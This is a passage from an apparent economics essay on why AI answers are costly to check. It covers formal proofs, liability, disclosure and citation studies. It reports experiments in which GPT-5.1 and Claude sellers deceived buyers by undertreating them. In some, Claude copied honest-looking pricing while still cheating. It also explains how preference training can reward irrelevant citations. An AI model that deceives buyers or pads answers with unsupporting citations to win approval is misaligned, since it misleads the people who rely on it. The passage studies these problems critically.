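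Someone also has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Suppose someone wrote instead that no single choice of *a*, *b* and *c* satisfies the equation for every such *n*. This is much easier to prove, because *c* would have to be larger than *a* and *b*, so *c*ⁿ would eventually exceed *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ. Lean would accept a proof of this weaker statement, even though it doesn't prove Fermat's theorem.

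A formal proof may also cover only part of a result. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six papers from OpenAI about spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. That proof does not establish the papers' other results, such as the claim that there are infinitely many of these spaces.

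For the clerk's email, an insurer could turn its policies into formal rules and have a program prove that the $5,000 figure follows from them. A person would still need to confirm that the rules matched the policy wording. A proof from those rules could not show that the insurer had approved the claim, because approval is recorded in the claims file.

#### What formalization costs

Formalizing one textbook page used to take a person about 40 hours, according to *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (Thakker, 2026), or $2,400 at $60 an hour. Thakker contrasts this with the 17 hours OpenAI took to formalize its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and estimates that costs have fallen roughly ten-thousandfold. But the 17 hours are elapsed time, during which many models may have been working at once, so they can't be compared directly with 40 hours of one person's labor.

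Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem gives a better basis for an estimate. The original 1995 proof was 129 pages and took months to verify by hand (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). Claude agents wrote the Lean version in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) puts the output at roughly 6 billion tokens.

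At Flash's output price, 6 billion tokens would cost $22,500. A model able to do the work would probably cost more, and at ten times the price the bill would be $225,000. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalize the theorem, says the underlying literature runs to thousands of pages. If it were 2,000 pages, the output tokens would cost $11 to $113 a page, compared with $2,400 for human labor. These token costs leave out the tokens the agents read, the computers they ran on and the researcher who directed them.

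In November, Anthropic repeated the proof in 28.7 hours with a third of the output tokens. The second run had a head start because its agents received a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas the first run had already proved. It also needed 1,000 virtual machines, because a single shared machine had reached its limit at about 100 agents.

Formalization can now follow a discovery quickly. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and they finished the Lean version the next day, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). Understanding the proof takes longer, and OpenAI says in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that it asked outside experts to organize groups to study this and two other results, which it calls "raw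 research data".

The quality of automatic formalization has also improved. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Meta's attempt to formalize 26 textbooks, published in May 2026, was full of errors, but that experts were satisfied with Anthropic's proof and several later ones from the startup Axiom Math. When Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, it found 96 minor errors that human reviewers had presumably missed in 47 published papers. Even so, only about a third of the hundreds of results that OpenAI announced on 6 October came with formal proofs.

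The computing needed to formalize a page costs perhaps $100 or less, so an hour of an expert's time to check the formal statement could cost as much.

### More work than reviewers can check

AI has made it easier to write mathematical papers, but people still have to decide which ones deserve attention. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. Its program committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC's public list shows 1,665. If each paper were read by three of the committee's 99 members, each member would read about 50 papers, compared with about 24 if there were 800 submissions.

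The committee worries that authors can now make progress on important problems without understanding them. It adopted several experimental rules for 2027:

- No author may appear on more than five papers.
- Authors must give their names and post their papers publicly before the deadline.
- One of the authors must explain the work in a 20- to 30-minute video.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI, but authors must disclose any substantial use.

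The rules move some of the work of checking to the authors. A person who doesn't understand a paper will find it hard to explain for 20 minutes, and public posting lets reviewers put the paper into an AI model without breaching confidentiality. Watching all 1,665 videos would take about 700 hours, but STOC's video instructions don't require reviewers to watch them. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. That saves time, but it could exclude a correct and important result whose author explains it badly.

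It is too early to tell whether the rules work. Submissions exceeded the committee's range even with the five-paper limit, though they might have risen further without it. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, limited each author to 20 papers, or to one if they were new to the field's main conferences. Its submissions still tripled, from 20,000 to 60,000.

Conferences can't easily find enough reviewers, because judging such work takes experience. Companies may face a similar shortage. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, Catalini warns that when companies give entry-level work to AI, employees lose the practice that teaches them to check it.

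Software maintainers have the same problem with security flaws. OpenAI's *Research* listing for November 2026 describes an automated system that found 948 flaws in Linux, each of which could let someone with limited access to a computer take control of it. The system also confirmed the flaws and wrote patches, which spares the maintainers much of the work. A maintainer can test whether a patch blocks an attack by running the attack before and after applying the patch. Checking that the patch doesn't break something else or leave another way in takes longer.

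If each review took two hours, reviewing the 948 patches would take about 1,900 hours, roughly a year of one person's work, and cost about $114,000 at $60 an hour. OpenAI pays to find the flaws, but the maintainers or their employers pay for the reviews. Attackers can exploit the flaws until the patches reach users.

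## Why competing sellers may supply too little verifiability

The companies that could make AI answers cheaper to check often don't pay for the checking or the errors. A company that sells an insurance assistant can recover the cost of better evidence only if errors cost the company money or if buyers pay extra for the evidence, which they won't do if they can't see the difference.

### Quality that buyers can't see

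*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) used second-hand cars to explain how hidden quality can ruin a market. Sellers know which cars have hidden faults and buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Some owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price. When they leave the market, the average quality of the remaining cars drops, and the price falls again.

The same thing could happen to AI answers. Suppose a well-supported answer costs 5 cents to produce and is worth 8 cents to the buyer. An unsupported answer that looks the same costs 0.3 cents and is worth 1 cent. If buyers believe that a share *λ* of answers are well supported, the most they will pay is

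8*λ* + 1 × (1 − *λ*) cents.

If buyers believe that half of the answers are well supported, they will pay up to 4.5 cents per answer. That doesn't cover the careful sellers' costs, so those sellers leave and the price falls to 1 cent. Careful sellers could stay only if buyers believed that at least 57% of answers were well supported. Each well-supported answer that goes unsold would have been worth 3 cents more to the buyer than it cost to produce.

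Someone who buys a bad car usually finds out eventually. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term "credence good" for a good or service whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it, such as a repair that may not have been necessary. An AI answer is only partly a credence good, because the clerk can open the policy and look up the deductible. But if a check costs hundreds of times as much as the email, she may seldom check. If the assistant overlooks an exclusion and nobody disputes the claim, the error may never be discovered.

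The standard model of these markets, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), covers three kinds of cheating. An AI seller can undertreat by using a cheap model on a question that needs a better one, overtreat by selling ten searches for a question that needs none, or overcharge by billing for one model and running a cheaper one.

### A seller that bears part of the harm

Catalini and colleagues model the incentive to verify among many deployers, companies that use AI agents. Each chooses how much effort to put into verification, and each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. A deployer bears only a fraction of the harm from its errors, so it stops when the next unit of effort would cost more than that fraction of the harm avoided. A planner who counted all the harm would verify more. If the fraction is zero, the deployer does not verify.

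The model has no numbers, but the clerk's email can supply some. Let *v* be the share of errors that the seller catches, at a cost of *kv*²/2 per email. With *k* = $10, catching every error costs $5, the same as the supervisor's check. If two drafts in a thousand understate the deductible by $4,000, the expected harm without any checking is *H* = $8. A seller that bears a share *s* of the harm minimizes

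*kv*²/2 + *sH*(1 − *v*).

The next bit of effort costs *kv* and saves the seller *sH*, so the seller chooses *v* = *sH*/*k*.

| Share of harm the seller bears | Errors caught | Cost of effort | Harm from missed errors | Total cost | Part the seller pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0 | $8.00 | $8.00 | $0 |
| One quarter | 20% | $0.20 | $6.40 | $6.60 | $1.80 |
| One half | 40% | $0.80 | $4.80 | $5.60 | $3.20 |
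| All | 80% | $3.20 | $1.60 | $4.80 | $4.80 |

Even a seller liable for all the harm catches only 80% of errors, because catching the rest would cost more than it saves. A seller that bears a quarter of the harm saves $1.80 per email by catching 20% instead, while other people lose $3.60. Making the seller bear half the harm still achieves three quarters of the possible saving, because the first errors are the cheapest to catch.

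Sellers may also be able to influence how much of the harm they pay for. Suppose a customer has to prove what went wrong before the seller pays, and a log would raise the seller's share of the harm from a quarter to a half. Even if the log itself were free, keeping it would cost the seller an extra $1.40 per email, although it would reduce the total cost by $1. The seller would have a reason not to keep a log unless a customer, a contract or a law required one.

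Full liability may not be enough either. Catalini and colleagues argue that verification also produces precedents, tools and safety knowledge that other companies can use. If catching all of one seller's errors would also prevent $2 of harm per email at other companies, the best choice overall is to catch them all, since (8 + 2)/10 = 1. A seller liable only for its own errors would still stop at 80%.

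Their formal version probably understates this problem. It assumes that effort works only by raising a common level of verification, and that each deployer is too small to change that level noticeably. A deployer acting alone would then make no effort, even if it were fully liable. It would make an effort only if some of the benefit stayed with its own answers, as most of it does in the example.

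### What competition adds

This calculation doesn't depend on the number of rivals, so a monopolist that bore a quarter of the harm would also catch only 20% of errors. The shortfall comes from incomplete liability. Competition can reduce or increase it, depending on who bears the other three quarters of the harm and whether they can tell sellers apart.

If the buyer bears the rest, a careful seller that catches 80% of errors has to charge $1.80 more than a careless one that catches 20%, but it cuts the buyer's expected loss from $4.80 to $1.20. A buyer who knows this will choose the careful seller, and competition will push the others to match it, but a buyer who sees only the prices will choose the careless one. If the insurer buys the assistant and its customers bear the losses, even a well-informed insurer may prefer the careless seller.

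Monopoly isn't a reliable remedy. Michael Spence showed in 1975 that a monopolist chooses quality to suit its marginal buyers, those who would leave if the price rose slightly. Suppose a web search costs the monopolist 1.4 cents, and marginal buyers value it at 1 cent while the average buyer values it at 8 cents. The monopolist won't add the search, because raising the price enough to cover its cost would drive away the marginal buyers. If marginal buyers valued evidence more than the average buyer did, the monopolist could supply too much of it.

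Competition adds some pressures of its own. When prices are close to costs, a seller has little margin to pay for a search that makes an email six times as expensive. Buyers can compare prices in seconds and notice a slow answer immediately, but they may never notice an overlooked exclusion. A seller that delays a new model for a month to test its citations also risks losing customers to a rival, whereas a monopolist would mostly make the same sales later.

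Catalini and colleagues present such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. Their example is two countries, and they extend the reasoning to AI labs. Country *i* maximizes

*U*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ − *ψm*ⱼ,

where *m* is a country's AI capability and *ψ* measures how much a rival's capability hurts. They conclude that both countries will cut safety to the minimum if safety slows progress. But the formula gives safety no value, so a country with no rival (*ψ* = 0) would cut it too. The formula does show why an agreement could be cheap. If *ψ* = 1 and both countries give up the same amount of capability, neither is worse off, though each would still gain by breaking the agreement.

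### Reputation and warranties

A seller that wants repeat business has a reason to be careful even when it isn't liable. If it handles 10,000 emails a month for an insurer, catching 20% of errors instead of 80% saves it $18,000 a month. If the insurer's future business is worth $500,000, carelessness is profitable only if the monthly chance of losing that business is below 3.6%. The chance of discovery may well be higher than that for wrong deductibles, because customers complain when a payment is too small, but it is lower for errors that nobody recognizes.

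A warranty can work sooner, because a seller that promises to pay for errors bears more of the harm they cause, and a careless seller can't afford to make the same promise. Catalini and colleagues expect that once errors become expensive for companies, they will compete on their ability to guarantee outcomes.

Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, models the limits of such promises. The buyer has to prove that the answer was wrong, so full compensation on average requires a payment of at least

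loss / chance of proving the failure.

The seller must also have the money, and a court must be willing to enforce the payment. If the buyer can prove 85% of failures, the payment for a $4,000 loss must be about $4,700. If the buyer checked the answer with a model that had the same blind spots, and these hid 40% of the otherwise provable failures, the chance of proof would fall to 51% and the payment would have to rise to about $7,800. By Bauer's reading, US courts enforce agreed damages only up to roughly the actual loss, so even $4,700 might be too high.

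Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, says he has not estimated these parameters from data. He also excludes cases where a definite test can settle the matter. A warranty on the deductible could therefore work well, since anyone with access to the policy record can look up the right figure, but a warranty on the judgment that wind rather than flood caused the damage would be harder to enforce.

### When buyers should distrust silence

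Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued in 1981 that good sellers will reveal their quality if they can prove it, which forces most of the others to do the same. Suppose four companies know that sources support 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of their assistants' claims. If none publishes its figure, buyers expect the average, 60%. The best company gains by publishing. Buyers then expect 50% from the other three, so the company at 70% publishes too. That lowers the expectation for the last two to 40%, so the company at 50% publishes. Only the company at 30% stays silent, and buyers can infer from its silence that it is the worst.

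If this argument held for AI answers, buyers could learn their quality without a law or a warranty. It requires companies to know their own figures, be able to prove them cheaply and be unable to lie about them. It also requires buyers to notice when a figure is missing and draw the right conclusion.

Cost alone can stop the process partway. Suppose an independent test is worth paying for only if publishing the result raises buyers' expectations of a company by more than 15 percentage points. The company at 90% gains 30 points and the company at 70% gains 20, so both publish. The company at 50% would gain only 10, so it stays silent along with the worst one, and buyers can't tell those two apart.

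Citation scores are also hard to compare because the same sentence can pass one test of citation accuracy and fail another, as in the deductible example. A weak seller can therefore choose a lenient test and publish a true but flattering score instead of publishing no score.

Buyers are often too trusting as well. Jin, Luca and Martin tested the argument in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player had private information and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the other had to guess it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many guessers were not skeptical enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses. Buyers of credence goods rarely get such feedback, so they have little chance to learn to be skeptical.

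*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* claims that voluntary disclosure becomes informative only when an audit, liability, a purchasing rule or a platform mandate backs it. That is too strong if a good seller can supply its own proof. For example, even without a mandate, an insurer can test whether a citation leads to the right clause. The claim is more convincing for facts that only the seller can observe, such as how many failed answers it left out of a published score.

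### Experiments with human and AI sellers

In the standard laboratory market for credence goods, four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, but only the seller can tell which. The expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while the cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the buyer. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

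Researchers compare three sets of rules. With no special rules, the seller can give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Under liability, the seller has to solve the buyer's problem. Under "verifiability", the buyer can observe which treatment the seller gave, so the seller has to charge the price of that treatment. This kind of verifiability is closer to a proof of which model ran, and is much narrower than being able to check an answer.

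In theory, competition and verifiability together are enough to make sellers honest. Sellers would charge 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, making a profit of 1 on either, so they would have no reason to give the wrong one. A seller that made more on one treatment than the other would reveal a motive to cheat and lose its buyers. Total market income would be 24 per round, compared with 12 without special rules.

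In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran this market for 16 rounds with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing all the buyers and sellers, and compared the results with a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter with human players. The table shows the share of big problems that sellers undertreated and the combined income of one buyer and one seller per round, which can't exceed 6 on average. "Reputation" means that buyers could recognize sellers from earlier rounds.

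| Market rules | Undertreatment, humans | Income, humans | Undertreatment, GPT-5.1 | Income, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rules | 73% | 3.57 | 100% | 3.65 |
| Reputation | 64% | 3.59 | 87% | 5.04 |
| Verifiability | 53% | 4.14 | 100% | 2.01 |
| Verifiability and reputation | 36% | 4.49 | 99% | 3.79 |

Among humans, reputation alone barely raised income. Verifiability raised it more, and the two together raised it most, but sellers still undertreated more than a third of the big problems. For GPT-5.1, verifiability reduced income, with or without reputation. Erlei and Meub explain that the model's buyers looked for low prices and ignored what the profit on each treatment revealed about the seller's motives, so competition lowered prices but didn't make sellers honest.

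The human and GPT-5.1 incomes are not directly comparable, because human sellers who attracted no buyers received 1.6 and the model's sellers received nothing. This difference in outside payments also affects the efficiency scores that Erlei and Meub report, because they measured each market against its own outside payments. With no special rules, the scores were 0.13 for humans and 0.47 for GPT-5.1, although the actual incomes were almost the same.

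The model's behavior also depended heavily on its instructions. The figures in the table are for sellers without a stated objective. When Erlei and Meub told sellers to care only about fairness, undertreatment fell to about 2% even without special rules. Those sellers roughly broke even without the rules but earned 0.85 per round when treatments were verifiable. So verifiability can make honesty profitable, even if it doesn't stop dishonest sellers from cheating.

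In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) had human buyers deal with sellers run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. The model was told to maximize the seller's profit. Buyers and sellers met only once, so reputation played no part. Without verifiability or liability, the market achieved 37% of the maximum income, compared with 61% when the sellers were human. Verifiability raised these figures only to 39% and 65%, while liability raised both to 84%.

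In one version, Erlei gave Claude data from the human market. Claude learned to set prices that earned the same profit on both treatments, which had been a fairly good sign of honesty among human sellers. The share of buyers willing to trade rose to 67%, the same as with human sellers, but Claude still gave everyone the cheap treatment. A seller of AI answers could similarly learn to add citations because buyers associate them with careful work.

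Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to Claude and choose its objective. In the market with no special rules, when buyers could not see the objective, 53% chose a seller whose model maximized the seller's profit. When they could see it, 11% did, and the share choosing a seller whose model maximized the joint income of buyer and seller rose from 20% to 58%. The market's income rose from 52% to 74% of the maximum. So buyers reward honesty when someone else guarantees the information and shows it to them.

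This experiment doesn't test whether sellers would reveal their objectives voluntarily, because Erlei controlled what buyers saw. The sellers' incomes suggest that many would not. Without special rules, sellers earned the most, 1.9 on average, when the model could only maximize their profit and buyers couldn't see this objective. They earned 1.5 when they chose the objective and buyers could see it. Under verifiability, sellers earned the most when buyers could see the objective.

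Both studies used models that are now old, and the sellers' dishonesty resulted partly from how the researchers described the game. The games also assume that sellers always know which treatment is right. An AI company often doesn't know whether an answer is correct, so it may unintentionally undertreat its buyers.

### Four stages of giving up on checks

Checkers can stop checking even when sellers haven't set out to hide anything. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* gives an account of this in four stages. By verification it means telling whether a piece of work came from someone with long experience of the subject or cheaply from a model. Checking is worthwhile if

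reliability of the check × difference in value ≥ cost of the check.

Suppose work by experienced people is worth $10 more than cheap work, and a $5 check can tell them apart with a reliability of 0.8. The check is worth $8, more than it costs, so evaluators use it. If better AI writing halves the reliability, the check is worth only $4 and evaluators stop checking. They then pay the same for both kinds of work, and experienced people leave, as owners of good cars do in Akerlof's used-car market.

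| Stage | Field | Evidence that the paper cites |
|---|---|---|
| Checks intact | Clinical medicine | Doctors still review AI-written discharge summaries |
| Penalties keep checks going | Law | Courts punish invented citations, and some require lawyers to certify their use of AI |
| Volume overwhelms checks | Academic publishing and software security | Single-factor papers using one US health database rose about 47-fold; at least 50 of 300 ICLR submissions contained invented citations that reviewers had missed |
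| Rewards ignore the source | Content platforms | YouTube says that labeling a video as AI-made does not limit its audience or its income |

The evidence is strongest for the third stage. In 2025, the software project cURL paid people who reported security flaws. About 20% of that year's submissions were AI-generated, and only about 5% of all reports were valid. Reviewers had to examine many worthless reports to find one real flaw, which is how, in theory, checking becomes uneconomic. The project stopped the payments at the end of January 2026. The evidence from the health database is weaker. The number of papers rose around the time that language models became widely available, but other causes may have contributed.

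The invented citations fit the theory less well. Reviewers could have found them easily and fairly reliably with a program, but they didn't check. Habit or a lack of time may explain that better than a calculation that checking wasn't worth the effort. A conference could fix the problem by running the program on every submission.

The examples also don't show erosion from one stage to the next, because each describes a different field at one point in time. Content platforms paid for views long before generative AI, so they had no check on the source to lose. In medicine, the cited studies show that a doctor's review is part of the procedure, but not how carefully the doctor reads. The paper doesn't measure the three quantities in its formula for any field, so one can fit the formula to almost any outcome afterwards by choosing suitable values.

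The legal example is the most relevant to sellers because they might also respond to penalties. But court sanctions show only that judges punish the invented citations they find. Establishing that penalties made lawyers check more would require comparing error rates before and after courts introduced penalties, or between courts with different rules.

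## Whether users notice and reward checkable answers

If evidence wins customers, sellers don't need the threat of penalties to supply it. But finding the right clause wins customers only if the clerk prefers an email citing that clause to one citing an unrelated clause.

### Votes for cited answers

Visitors to the comparison site LMArena ask their own questions and vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 12,652 votes from March to May 2025 on 13 models, nearly all with web search. The users came from 136 countries, but they were volunteers and probably keener on AI than most people.

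The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise votes into scores. In this model, the chance that answer A beats answer B is

1 / [1 + exp(−(*s*A − *s*B + *β* × *x*))],

where *s*A and *s*B are the scores of the two models that wrote the answers, and *x* is the scaled difference between the answers in some feature, such as the number of citations. The coefficient *β* measures how strongly that feature goes with winning. The table shows how often an answer would win if it were one unit ahead and the models had equal scores. In such analyses a unit is usually one standard deviation.

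| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims with a supporting citation | 0.29 | 57% |
| Claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.27 | 57% |
| Claims with a contradicting citation | Not significant | No clear difference |

Irrelevant citations helped almost as much as supporting ones, but this doesn't prove that voters ignore whether a source supports the claim. Longer answers contain more citations of both kinds, so both coefficients may partly reflect a preference for detail. An AI model labeled the citations, and it judged only about 800 conversations. Many of the sources it labeled "irrelevant" were loosely related to the claim or fell slightly short of supporting it, which a voter could easily miss. Contradicting citations may have been too rare for their effect to show.

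The number of citations mattered most when users asked for analysis. It had no significant effect when they asked for guidance, such as help with debugging, perhaps because they could try the advice and see whether it worked.

Experiments can separate the effect of citations from the effect of the text. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 US adults and added links for some participants. The links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Invalid and broken links had as much effect as valid ones. Links had a larger effect on people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology.

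In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found slightly more discerning users. Their 303 participants asked a chatbot their own questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant search results for the answer, and others were random ones taken from earlier participants' questions. Citations increased trust, but random ones increased it less than relevant ones, and five increased it no more than one. Participants could see a citation's web address by pointing at it, and many of the random addresses must have looked out of place.

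Users may therefore notice an off-topic link but miss an on-topic one that doesn't support the claim. The second kind was more common in the citation audits described earlier, and the clerk would face it if the email cited the right policy but the wrong clause.

Adding links raised trust, but trust fell when Li and Aral colored the passages in which the model had low confidence. It fell less when they also marked the high-confidence passages. A seller could therefore lose customers' trust by showing them where an answer might be wrong, even though adding broken links gains trust.

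Counting citations is a poor way to choose an accurate assistant. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) audited chatbots' answers to news questions. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate but the third-highest accuracy, at 93.7%. GPT-5 had the second-highest citation rate and ranked fifth in accuracy, at 85.0%.

### Expert judges and model judges

Experts who can open the sources appear to be harder to impress. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied two sets of votes on cited answers to scientific questions. SciArena has 12,249 usable comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA has 169 by annotators with PhD-level expertise. They controlled for the answers' length and overlap in content.

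An answer one standard deviation ahead in source variety was more likely to win, by 1.8 percentage points in SciArena and 11.7 in ResearchQA. An answer equally far ahead in total citations was less likely to win, by 3.5 and 6.5 points respectively. When variety stays the same, a higher total mostly means citing the same sources again, so this result conflicts less than it seems to with LMArena's, where voters favored answers that cited more sources.

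The ResearchQA judges also penalized answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list. An answer lost 10.1 points with a one-standard-deviation increase in mismatches. This is evidence that the judges paid attention to whether a citation can be followed, though a reader can spot such a mismatch without opening any of the sources.

Developers often use AI models as judges because experts are expensive. Hou and colleagues had four open-weight models judge the same pairs without access to the sources. The models also favored variety, but they showed no comparable penalty for mismatched citations. The researchers then damaged the reference lists in ResearchQA. Scrambled titles, which look wrong on the page, and false years made the models 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer the damaged answer. Swapping the links so that titles no longer matched their web addresses, which mainly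 harms readers who click, made them only 2 to 4 points less likely to do so.

People also care more about citations for some statements than for others. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked 402 people which of two Wikipedia sentences more needed a citation, using 2,596 pairs. People favored medical sentences over all seven other categories. They chose sentences with numbers in 61.9% of those sentences' comparisons, and all eleven models tested chose them less often. GPT-5 nearly matched people, while Mistral Small chose such sentences 22.6% less often than people did. A model like Mistral Small might leave the clerk's $5,000 deductible uncited.

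Even the best model agreed with people on only 62.7% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the disagreement is probably a matter of taste, since only one person judged each pair.

### From preferences to training and rankings

Votes like these can shape the next model. In a common method, a developer first trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*, by minimizing

−log *σ*(*r*preferred − *r*rejected).

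Here *σ* is the S-shaped function used above to turn a difference in scores into a chance of winning. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. If the preferred answers tend to have more citations, the reward model can learn to reward citations in themselves. A reward model whose only input is the text can't check what the cited page contains. The language model may then learn to attach more links without getting better at finding support, even if nobody at the company intends this.

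Training can also improve how models cite sources, though not always. Ando and Harada used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of choices without a separate reward model. Agreement with people rose by 9.7% for Mistral Large and by 11.8% for Llama 1B, which had started at chance level, but fell by 1.6% for Llama 70B.

Rankings give sellers another reason to please voters. LMArena converts its scores to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a coefficient of 0.27 is worth

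400 × 0.27 / ln 10 ≈ 47 points.

In Miroyan and colleagues' ranking, Perplexity's Sonar Pro was fifth, 51 points behind the leader. If irrelevant citations cause people to prefer an answer, a developer could close most of a gap that size by getting one unit ahead in irrelevant citations.

Statistical correction can weaken this incentive. When Miroyan and colleagues adjusted for length, the number of citations and the types of sources, the models' scores moved closer together. But adjusting for the number of citations also removes credit for useful ones. Rewarding citations that support an answer's claims would require checking the cited pages.

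A simple vote also leaves out how much the difference matters. A vote for an email with the right deductible over one that understates it by $4,000 counts the same as a vote for a friendlier greeting. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) therefore had labelers state how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. These amounts would give serious errors more weight if the labelers noticed them.

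Hou and colleagues recommend giving human judges clear rules on citations and tools that show the key passages, and letting model judges open the sources. The extra work need not be expensive. At $30 an hour, two more minutes on each comparison would cost $1, or about $12,700 for as many comparisons as LMArena had votes. Specialists would charge several times more, but the developer would pay only once.

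### What people click and what they say

People rarely open the sources in AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* covers 68,879 distinct Google searches made by 900 US adults in March 2025. Users clicked on a source in the AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

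Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that the difference in clicks on ordinary results remained after they accounted for the wording of the search and each person's habits. The 1% may be somewhat low, because they counted only the first three sources in each summary. They also collected the summaries in April, so some people had probably seen a different version. In addition, a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more".

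A randomized experiment confirms that the summaries reduce visits to other sites. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Chrome users and hid the summaries from some of them for two weeks. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it clicked through to outside sites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't, a drop of 38%. A later revision put the drop at 39.8%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

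People who had a summary read fewer sources than people who didn't, but the two groups were equally satisfied with their searches. Over 95% of users either noticed no change in the page or weren't sure. A seller would therefore learn little from satisfaction surveys about whether users can check the answers.

Not everyone checks references, even when asked to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of nine AI assistants. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, but the click rate was still only about 12%. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including with some assistants that had poor references. The sample is too small to establish a rate for other users.

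In surveys, people report much more checking. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that about a third of respondents in six countries said they consistently click through to the sources of AI search answers, while 28% said they rarely or never do. In a British survey for a publishers' association, one in four ChatGPT users said they click on links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

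A later figure from the same institute is far lower because it is a share of all respondents, most of whom don't use chatbots for news. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), a co-author of its annual news survey says that 4% of respondents always or often click through from chatbots to news sources, compared with 19% from search engines. Among respondents who use chatbots for news, the share is 42%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The two figures agree, since about 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week and 42% of that group is about 4% of all respondents.

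The surveys and the tracking data cover different countries and products, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If a third of Pew's panel had opened a source in one out of every ten summaries they saw, the click rate would have been over 3%. Survey respondents may remember the few times they checked something important, or give the answer that sounds responsible.

### Why a few checks may be enough

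Opening a source isn't always worth the time. If it takes 30 seconds and the reader's time is worth $30 an hour, the check costs 25 cents. Oumi found that 91% of the AI Overviews it tested were correct. At that accuracy, even a check that catches every error is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost the reader more than about $2.80. In many searches, such as one for an actor's age, a mistake would cost less than that.

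Some users also check AI answers without clicking the cited links. Many respondents in the six-country survey said they verify AI answers about health and politics through traditional sources. Someone who reads a summary about a drug and then goes straight to a hospital's website has checked it, but Pew's data would not show a click on a cited source. PPC Land reports that chatbot users who click through to news sites do so mainly to verify information or learn about the publication.

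A small number of checks can protect everyone else if the seller can't predict which answers people will check. Take the seller from the earlier example that drafts 10,000 emails a month for an insurer, with errors in two drafts per thousand. If it catches 20% of the errors, 16 wrong emails go out each month, and if it catches 80%, only 4 do. Suppose readers open the source for a random 1% of emails, and doing so always exposes an error. The chance of at least one discovery in a month is

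careless seller: 1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

careful seller: 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 4%.

This seller saved $18,000 a month by being careless and put $500,000 of future business at risk. With an 11-percentage-point difference in the chance of discovery, carelessness stops being profitable if the insurer would drop the seller after at least one in three discoveries.

Real users check answers selectively and imperfectly. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants checked only 9.8% of the answers that had citations, although 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one. The answers people checked received lower trust ratings, which suggests that people check what already looks doubtful. A wrong deductible in a fluent email doesn't look doubtful, so it may go unchecked. A reader who does find an error protects others only by complaining, switching to another seller or warning people, and a casual user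 is unlikely to do any of these over a search result.

### What people would pay

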